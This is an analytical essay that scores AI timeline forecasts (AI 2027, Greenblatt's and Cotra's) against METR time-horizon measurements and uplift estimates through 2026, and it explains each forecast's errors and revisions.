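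They later reported a bug in how the code calculated how much AI speeds up research in the period before a superhuman coder exists. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, they meant the factor halfway there to be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. They estimated that the bug shifted the model's median by about nine months, which is a large effect for a forecast whose headline is a single year.

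Their other method starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to cross several gaps between that benchmark and real work. The first gap is crossed when AI can do month-long, well-specified projects at 80% reliability. Lifland's median estimate for this was 18 months at 2024's rate of progress. His medians for the other gaps, which include handling large codebases, working without ready-made tests, and speed and cost, add up to another 24 or 25 months. The first gap therefore accounts for less than half of the estimated time between saturating RE-Bench and reaching a superhuman coder.

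The forecasters' own medians differed from the results of both methods because they also considered factors outside the models. Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. *AI 2027* describes something close to their most likely single year, which comes well before the median in a distribution with a long tail. *Comments on AI 2027* includes a fair complaint that naming the scenario after 2027 was odd, because by the authors' own beliefs events would probably falsify the warning just before people needed it. A miss by the scenario also counts only partly against forecasters who expected slower progress.

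### titotal's critique of the curve

In a long, part-by-part critique of the model, the pseudonymous writer titotal identified the rate at which doublings speed up as a crucial assumption. It matters because, under the formula for shrinking doublings, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months in total. That total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite by December 2028 regardless of where it starts.

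In the discussion that followed, one critic compared runs of the superexponential case with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours. Under the formula, an AI that starts at 4 hours needs 33 months to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, and one that starts at 15 milliseconds, a horizon nearly a million times shorter, needs only 43. The formula therefore implausibly puts an AI limited to 15-millisecond tasks less than four years from automating a software company.

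The forecasters granted that this behaviour was probably wrong. They would have thought steep acceleration much less likely if they had started from a lower horizon, so they had in effect tuned the curve to the horizons of early 2025. They also called their implementation of the acceleration fairly crude. This answers the example with milliseconds, but the forecast still depends on a judgement that acceleration happens to begin at a horizon of about 15 minutes.

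Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for that judgement. The first was that METR's doubling time had already fallen, though this was based on few data points. The second was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan and correct their own work for a month can usually do so for two. They were unsure whether this applies to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

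The group also argued that the trend must reach infinity in finite time if some future AI outperforms people at tasks of every length, because that AI's horizon would be infinite. A physicist replied in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that the AI only needs a horizon longer than any task one person could finish in a lifetime. A working life of 40 years is about 80,000 hours, which is 18.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in early 2032. For a superhuman coder, which replaces individual engineers, the physicist seems to be right, and the group's argument gives no reason to prefer a curve that becomes infinite.

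The assumption remained just as important in the model that the group published in December 2025. When a commenter on titotal's critique set the model's parameter for the difficulty of successive doublings so that horizons grow exponentially with effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the forecast for full automation of coding was 2042. Past horizons cannot show which curve is right, as Moss demonstrated for METR's data, so forecasters have little past evidence to guide their choice of the most important assumption. The group defended publishing a flawed model on the grounds that it at least lets other people see that choice and argue with it.

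### Three curves for one scenario

To compare reality with *AI 2027*, the group picked a central trajectory from the simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. On this trajectory, the 80% horizon grows from 15 minutes to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, in the 21 months to the end of 2026. That takes 8.9 doublings, or one every 2.4 months on average. If the first doubling took the median 4.5 months, each later one took 10% less time than the one before, and AI did not speed up the research, the horizon would be only about 16 hours by then. The runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 are the model's fast ones, so the trajectory picked from them is much faster than the central run of the whole model.

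The graph that the group first shared with the scenario showed a steeper curve. Naam describes it as predicting that by November 2026 AI would be doing tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that the curve contained an error and links to a graph of both trajectories, but does not explain the error. It may have been the nine-month bug, though the note that describes that bug does not mention the graph.

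A third curve comes from the December 2025 model, in which the group drew a trajectory by hand to match the scenario's speed. It reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, 17 times as long as three weeks, for the same scenario and date. The group had not made the scenario faster. The gap reflects how little anyone knows about what horizon corresponds to automated coding, since a curve that must reach a higher horizon by early 2027 will also be higher at the end of 2026.

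### The grading of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 using pace multipliers, which divide the time a change took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the multiplier is about a third.

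For 80% time horizons, the group reported that progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the central trajectory and 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph it had first shared. After ten months, for example, the measured horizon would match the one the central trajectory reaches at 10.4 months and the one the graph reaches at 6.6 months. The group added that its newer forecasting model, had it existed in April 2025, would have produced a score between the two.

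The lower score should be recorded because readers saw the erroneous graph. The central trajectory is a better test of the model, but the group chose it after much of the year's results were known, so 1.04 is a little less impressive than it looks.

The other metrics were more mixed.

| Metric | *AI 2027* | Reality | 
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
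| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | rising through 2025 | by the end of 2025, about where the scenario began |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The research speed-up scored badly mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. After a randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, the group concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. Its estimates for the end of 2025 were then similar to its original estimates for the start.

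The group estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and all 15 together had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to combine the results within each category and then average the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. It did so because most of the uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so accurate hardware predictions are weak evidence about the rest. That argument is sensible, and the group deserves credit for choosing the less flattering number. But the same 15 results gave figures from 58 to 84%, depending on the method, so the second digit of "65%" means very little.

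At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the group regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of its predicted pace, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise from the earlier grade may come from a change in what the group counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also began to grade the research speed-up from public and internal models separately. The biggest miss was now public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the group tracked. As one reader pointed out, public concern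 has no bearing on how fast AI improves.

### The test at the end of 2026

The central trajectory reaches an 80% time horizon of three weeks (120 working hours) at the end of December 2026. The latest 80% horizon available from TH1.1 is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 4.9 doublings lower. But that model dates from early 2026, when the trajectory was also much lower than three weeks.

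GPT-6 Astra is a fairer comparison. Faisal reports that its horizon is a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the usual fivefold ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. That is about a fifteenth of what the trajectory requires, a provisional error of −3.9 doublings.

The fivefold ratio adds uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. If GPT-6 Astra had the same ratio, its 80% horizon would be under four hours and the error about −5 doublings. The forecast is too high at any plausible ratio, because even the 50% horizon is 1.6 doublings short. A later release would probably not change that. The trend allows about one more doubling by the end of December, which would still leave the forecast 2.9 doublings too high. If horizons keep doubling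 every 3.6 months, AI will reach 120 hours at 80% in about November 2027, eleven months late.

The other two curves were less accurate. If "months" means at least two months, the graph first shared was more than five doublings too high. The hand-drawn curve's one-year horizon was eight doublings too high if it refers to 80% success.

The forecast could be on pace in February and this far off by December because its curve steepened sharply in 2026. At the end of 2025 the best 80% horizon was a little over an hour, if GPT-5.2 had the usual ratio. The group found reality almost exactly on pace, so the forecast trajectory must have been at roughly the same place. To reach that point from 15 minutes, the trajectory had needed to double only every four months. To reach 120 hours within 2026, it needed 6.6 more doublings, or one every 1.8 months, but actual horizons kept doubling about every 3.6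 months. The 2025 result had tested only the early, gentler part of the curve, which is hard to tell apart from a plain exponential.

Even the good score for 2025 depended on when the forecast was graded. In November 2025, the longest 80% horizon on METR's TH1.0 suite was 32 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The forecast model's median doubling time of 4.5 months, held constant, would have given 51 minutes, so someone grading that month would have found the forecast 0.7 doublings too high. By February 2026, METR had a new suite and results for newer models, and the group adjusted its calculation for the change of suite.

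On a steep curve, a pace multiplier can also hide large gaps in the time horizon. If the trajectory's doublings were evenly spaced through 2026, it would have passed eight hours around the end of May, some 14 months after the starting point. The measured horizon reached eight hours in early September, after about 17 and a half months, which gives a multiplier of 0.8. By then the trajectory would have been at about 26 hours, more than three times the measured horizon. The August grade of 70 to 90% is therefore consistent with the provisional error of nearly four doublings. The multiplier is useful for estimating when a milestone will arrive, but anyone who used the scenario to guess what AI could do this December needs the error in doublings.

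The inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic chose have held up far better than the scenario's trajectory. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours in September 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon is about 7 hours. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 8 hours, or about 5 after subtracting two thirds of a doubling to adjust for one change of task suite. The adjusted figure falls between the two cases to which they gave most of their probability, so they were roughly right about how fast horizons would grow from what they knew in April 2025. The scenario's date also required growth at the fast end of their distributions or a large contribution from AI to its own development, and neither has shown up in the horizons, at least in public models.

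The group had warned in February that the indicators for 2026 would probably not justify high confidence that a takeoff would or would not happen in 2027. The miss makes a superhuman coder in March 2027 much less likely under the model's assumptions. It rules one out only if such a coder actually needs a horizon of weeks or years on METR's tasks.

### The revised forecasts

The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In May 2025 Lifland revised the time-horizon model in response to feedback, which moved its median from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described a replacement that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland's own median had moved less, since he had never fully trusted the old model.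 He later said he was glad he had allowed for unknown mistakes in it.

The milestones changed along with the dates. The December model predicts the arrival of an automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August and November 2026, the group also forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. This milestone is harder to reach because research includes choosing what to try.

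| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Time horizons caused much of the April shift. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited the faster trend on TH1.1 and the results for new models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

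A calculation with constant doubling times shows how much each change contributes. It starts from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a fifth of the model's 50% horizon. At 5.5 months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches three years of work in April 2031. At four months per doubling, it reaches three years in November 2029 and one year in May 2029. The new doubling time, which came from measurements, accounts for 17 of the 23 months. The cut from three years to one accounts for the other six and came from Kokotajlo's impression of a single model.

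In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons. It argued that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people who disagree about superexponential growth get very different dates from the same data. It also began estimating the date from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and gave uplift the most weight.

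The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and put the level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, until about May 2028.

The end point matters much less for uplift than for horizons. In 2025, Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon were 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at their median rate. Raising the uplift an automated coder needs from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months. But the starting point is now uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April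 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from 1.2 leads to an automated coder in 2029, and starting from 4 leads to one in September 2027. By switching from horizons to uplift, the group got a clearer target but a quantity that is harder to measure, since METR can measure a horizon without asking programmers how much faster they feel.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

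By METR's estimates, Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace and would have improved them at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplied its progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the group's.

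The scenario's time horizons are thus nearly four doublings too high, yet the research speedup that long horizons were supposed to bring is apparently ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms supply half of AI progress and computing power most of the rest. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, an overall factor of 1.7 requires that half to run 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's 1.9. If METR's figures are right, AI can speed up research a great deal while still failing at about half of week-long tasks, presumably because people divide up the work and catch the failures. Anthropic's internal models may also have longer horizons than any public model.

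The result is sensitive to METR's figures, though. At the low end of METR's range, the pace is 1.3 times the old one. If AI still supplied 80% of that increase, it would multiply overall progress by about 1.2 and the algorithmic half by less than 1.5, which would put reality behind the scenario again.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates, and none of those they list extrapolates time horizons.

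| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Rising speed-up of software research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
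| Staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company over the same few months. The earliest date is the least trustworthy, because it relies on the few runs that match an observation the model gave less than a 4% chance. That observation seems to have come true, so the model may be wrong, and keeping only the matching runs does not fix it. AI research also tends to accelerate very steeply in those runs. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They discuss why their model failed, without reaching firm conclusions, and say that they published quickly and may have made errors.

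Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also doubts that METR's report should have been such a shock. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. Some forecasters had discounted that estimate, with some reason, as a company's claim about itself, so part of the November revision was a change in whom they believed.

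All the group's new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If AI companies or governments hold back development in 2027, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of that year will not show that the forecast was wrong.

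## Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, moved his dates later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026, as the AI Futures Project did. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast for the end of the year, and by early March she thought it was much too low. Both published numbers for METR's time horizon and later explained their errors. Greenblatt had allowed for faster progress in 2025 than AI made, while Cotra had expected slower progress in 2026 than it has made so far.

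### Eight hours by August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Developers were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and they might get much larger training runs to work well. In August, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) that this could have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by then, and could also have meant nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. The best horizon passed 8 hours about six months later, between the releases of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

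Greenblatt called such fast progress "pretty plausible" but gave it no probability. His other numbers imply a rough minimum. At the start of 2025 he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 25%. By August he had cut it to about 15%. If he cut it only because 2025 had not been very fast, his earlier 25% was an average of 15% and the estimate he would have given after a very fast year, weighted by how likely he thought each case was. Even if a very fast year would have made him certain of automation by 2029, he must have given such a year a probability of at least 12%. If it would have raised his estimate to 50%, the probability was 29%. That such fast progress did not happen is therefore only weak evidence of bad judgement.

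In his new forecast, Greenblatt expected steady progress, with METR's horizon doubling every 170 days for the next two years or so. He calculated that it had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, but he thought the data fitted a single jump with o3 followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew at about the old rate, doubling every 197 days, but that estimate uses only two models. A reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Later results support the reader's doubt. The best horizon on the same task suite had more than doubled 109 days after GPT-5's release, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

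Greenblatt used his 170-day doubling time to estimate when AI would reach longer tasks. Two working weeks (80 hours) is 5.1 doublings above GPT-5's 50% horizon, so AI would reach it around the start of 2028. One working month is 8.7 doublings above GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so reaching it would take four years. He added a shorter forecast at about the same time in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, where a simple extrapolation gave month-long tasks at 50% in three years. The table compares his dates with those that follow from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and its estimated 80% horizon of 8 hours.

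| Horizon | Greenblatt's date | From GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months | From GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 170 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks at 50% | start of 2028 | December 2026 | February 2027 |
| 1 month at 50% | about September 2028 | April 2027 | August 2027 |
| 1 month at 80% | about August 2029 | December 2027 | September 2028 |

Even if growth slowed immediately to the rate he expected, AI would reach all three about a year before his dates. At his rate, the horizon would grow from 3 hours for GPT-5 on TH1.1 to about 15 hours in September 2026. The measured horizon was about 1.4 doublings longer, but that score is provisional and includes any increase due to TH2.

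He also gave a 25% chance of a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days. At the recent pace, the chance is now close to 50%, although GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is an estimate and could easily be twice the true value.

The evidence so far favors Greenblatt in one of his disagreements with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo saw a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, averaging one every 85 days, before AI could do month-long tasks with an 80% success rate. Greenblatt put the chance at 10 or 15%. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, which is shorter than Greenblatt's central forecast but longer than 85 days.

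Greenblatt expected that after reaching a month-long horizon, AI would need about two more years (his median) to automate research engineering fully, and then between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. METR can't yet test either estimate.

### Years of work on software that is cheap to check

Greenblatt changed his mind in early 2026, after Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations and Opus 4.6 then beat his revised ones. He had also seen agents make progress on projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on one kind of software task.

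The forecast covers tasks that are reasonably difficult, easy and cheap to verify, and possible using only ideas already on the internet. An example is building a faster replacement for an existing program, where the agent can compare the two programs' output. Greenblatt expected a much shorter horizon at 90% success, more like hours or days than months.

He thinks agents do so well on these tasks because they can write tests and then use them to guide their work for a very long time. If an agent makes a bad decision, a test fails, and the agent tries something else. Several agents can write tests independently, so that one faulty test does less damage. Having results that are easy to check also helps during training.

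METR's tasks give the agent only part of this advantage. A program marks each attempt, so developers can train on similar tasks, but the agent often can't run an equivalent check while it works. Greenblatt expects agents to do much worse on tasks that only the developer can check than on tasks they can check themselves, with a smaller further drop on tasks that nobody can check easily. Better scaffolding, the software that organises an agent's work, might help moderately on METR's suite, but he attributes most of the difference to the tasks.

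Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on his favoured tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's, up from the factor of four he had previously expected, and said that a factor well over 100 was plausible. For March 2026 he put the horizon between one month and several years, provided the agent could spend about as much as the human work would cost. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 20 gives 240 hours, or a month and a half of full-time work, which is close to the bottom of that range.

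His forecast for December requires fast growth from there. If "several years" means three and "years to decades" means 2 to 20 years, the middle of his range rises from about six months to about six years. That is 3.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 2.7 months. He thought superexponential growth had already begun on these tasks, because an agent that notices and fixes all its mistakes can keep working indefinitely.

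Nobody has published a horizon for this class of task, so the forecast can't yet be scored. The 40-hour horizon on TH2 doesn't refute it, because Greenblatt never claimed that the horizon on METR's tasks would be years long. His own trials give some idea of what a test would involve. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then set agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects but lacked some features, and the code quality was low.

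A trial like that is hard to grade as a pass or a failure. The agents failed at multi-year projects if passing requires a finished product, but they may have passed if it requires only a year of useful progress. The forecast's "years to decades" therefore depends heavily on the grader's standard, even though each small part of the project is easy to check. Public demonstrations also mostly show attempts that went well, while measuring a 50% horizon requires a fair sample of tasks.

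The distinction between tasks whose results take little time or compute to check and those that take a lot has better support. Greenblatt gave agents a research task that required improving something already well optimised, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They lacked good ideas for what to try and wasted time waiting for experiments. METR found something similar in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Success in the contest is clearly measured, but each test requires a training run. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI gives better value than a person, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which is far less than months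 or years.

OpenAI's internal figures also fit his account. He was unsure whether building reinforcement-learning environments counts as easy to check, since a flawed environment can look fine. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, but the tasks were ordinary office and research work that no test suite can grade.

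Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much shorter horizons are on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite. He thought they were only two or three times shorter and that the gap was not growing quickly. Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons predicted from METR's trend are now 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. METR's human times reflect how long a newcomer to the code would take, which can be several times as long as someone who knows it would need. If the companies instead estimate how long their own researchers would take, that alone could explain a large part of Naam's gap, but it is unlikely to reduce a factor of 33 to 2 or 3.

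### Back to the starting probability

Greenblatt's date for automated AI research moved much less than his forecast for software. Most AI research does not meet his conditions, because the experiments are expensive to run or because choosing and interpreting them takes good judgement. He thought AI's judgement in this area was improving much more slowly than its general skill as an agent.

| Date of forecast | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 |
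|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% |
| August 2025 | about 15% |
| Spring 2026 | about 26% |

The 2026 figure uses a strict definition, under which firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Greenblatt revised his forecast twice, after GPT-5's disappointing result and after the surprising models that followed, and ended up almost exactly where he began.

Greenblatt also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research during 2026. Zvi reports that he had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's November estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7. The low end of METR's estimates, about 1.2, is within his range.

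### Cotra's 24 hours

In December 2024, Cotra made forecasts for 2025, which she scored before making new ones. She overestimated progress on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she answered, OpenAI announced a jump on FrontierMath from about 2% to 24%. She predicted annualised AI revenue of $17 billion, but the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion.

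On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of 31 December. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. She knew METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon, but she did not adjust her forecast for the effect of changing the tasks.

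The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1.0. Cotra remembered the long-run trend as two doublings a year, so she doubled 5 hours twice to get 20 hours. She then raised the forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up.

Cotra later worked through the calculation more carefully in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the doubling time is T years, a horizon of 5 hours grows in one year to

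H = 5 × 2^(1/T)

Her three choices of T give very different results. The slopes differ because growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, as Epoch AI also found. Cotra counted from 1 January, but later noticed that she should have counted from the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The last column uses the November date.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, from 1 January | From 24 November |
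|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16.4 h | 19 h |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 h | 53 h |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 h | 68 h |

Her median of 24 hours was much closer to the slow trend than to the fast ones. With the corrected starting date, both fast trends end above her 80th percentile. She concluded that she should have given them more weight, and that using the previous year's growth would have worked better than using the previous seven years'. She had given little thought to the 3.5-month doubling time because she had absorbed the rule of two doublings a year.

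Cotra might have noticed from another of her January forecasts that her time horizon forecast was too low. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, continuing its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, a 15-point rise would double it three times, from 5 hours to 40, which was the 80th percentile of her horizon forecast.

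The index forecast has been accurate so far. Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 15.5 points a year, the index would have reached about 164 by early September, when OpenAI began releasing the model.

### Over 100 hours

Cotra raised her horizon forecast after about seven weeks. Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February, half her median forecast for December, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after another ten months of such progress.

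Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She looked at the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts, including four that it solved every time. These results are consistent with a 12-hour horizon, though they may seem to suggest a longer one. The model solved the other ten tasks between one and five times in six attempts, so it passed between 30 and 65% of all attempts at the 19 tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 19.

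The pace of progress better explains Cotra's new number. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December takes three doublings, or one about every 3.5 months, which is the doubling time for 2025 alone that she had neglected in January. She also pointed to projects such as a browser and a C compiler, where agents had done well-specified work that would take a person weeks or months. Greenblatt distinguished such tasks from METR's, so they are weaker evidence about METR's suite.

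Compared with GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on TH2, the January median is 0.7 doublings too low and the March forecast is at least 1.3 doublings too high. Both scores are provisional. The measured value is at the very top of the range to which Cotra gave a 60% probability, and it is above that range if the press's "working week" means 45 hours.

However, the model with the 40-hour horizon is from September, and both forecasts are for the end of December. A fairer comparison uses the horizon each forecast implies for early September, assuming growth at a steady rate.

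| Forecast | For 31 December 2026 | Implied in early September | Error in doublings against 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 24 h | 15 h | +1.4 |
| March | over 100 h | about 47 h | −0.2 |

By this comparison, the March forecast was almost on schedule. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 85 hours at the end of December and would pass 100 in late January. But that growth would count only if METR tested a newer model before the deadline. The March forecast will be the closer of the two if METR has reported a horizon of more than 49 hours by then.

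The change of tasks creates more doubt than the dates do. Moving from TH1.0 to TH1.1 raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 0.15 doublings but GPT-5's by 0.64, and nobody has published the effect of moving to TH2. If TH2 added two thirds of a doubling, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of about 25 hours on the older tasks. The January median would then be almost exactly right for September, but still too low for December if growth continued. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler studied matter less here, because Cotra was predicting METR's future figures from its existing ones, and an error that affected both equally would cancel out.

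Cotra had doubted that METR's staff could make enough new tasks to keep up with the models through the end of the year. Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer tasks in November, so she was too pessimistic about that.

She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. This has almost certainly not happened. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, whereas someone who thought the agents could replace the team would presumably have given up the whole team.

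It is not embarrassing for a 10% forecast to fail. Cotra has since become more worried. After METR's report on Anthropic, she said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also called for far more and better concrete evidence, because Anthropic had redacted much of what METR saw.

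### Whether a month-long task is one task

In her March forecast, Cotra suspected that "time horizon" may stop having a definite meaning once horizons reach several weeks of work, because long tasks are usually collections of shorter ones.

An hour of debugging a failing test is very hard to split between people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed, and whoever takes the next step needs to have all of it in mind. A simple browser game that takes a day is a little easier to split, but the person writing the rules keeps discovering things that affect the graphics. A month of work on an online shop splits quite well, since one programmer can build the checkout while another builds the stock list. A written design helps even someone working on the shop alone. Companies nearly always split projects that take several years.

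In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could together do projects of any size. Some would divide up the work, others would do the parts, and written records would replace one person's memory of the whole. Their time horizon would then go from two weeks to unlimited without any new skill.

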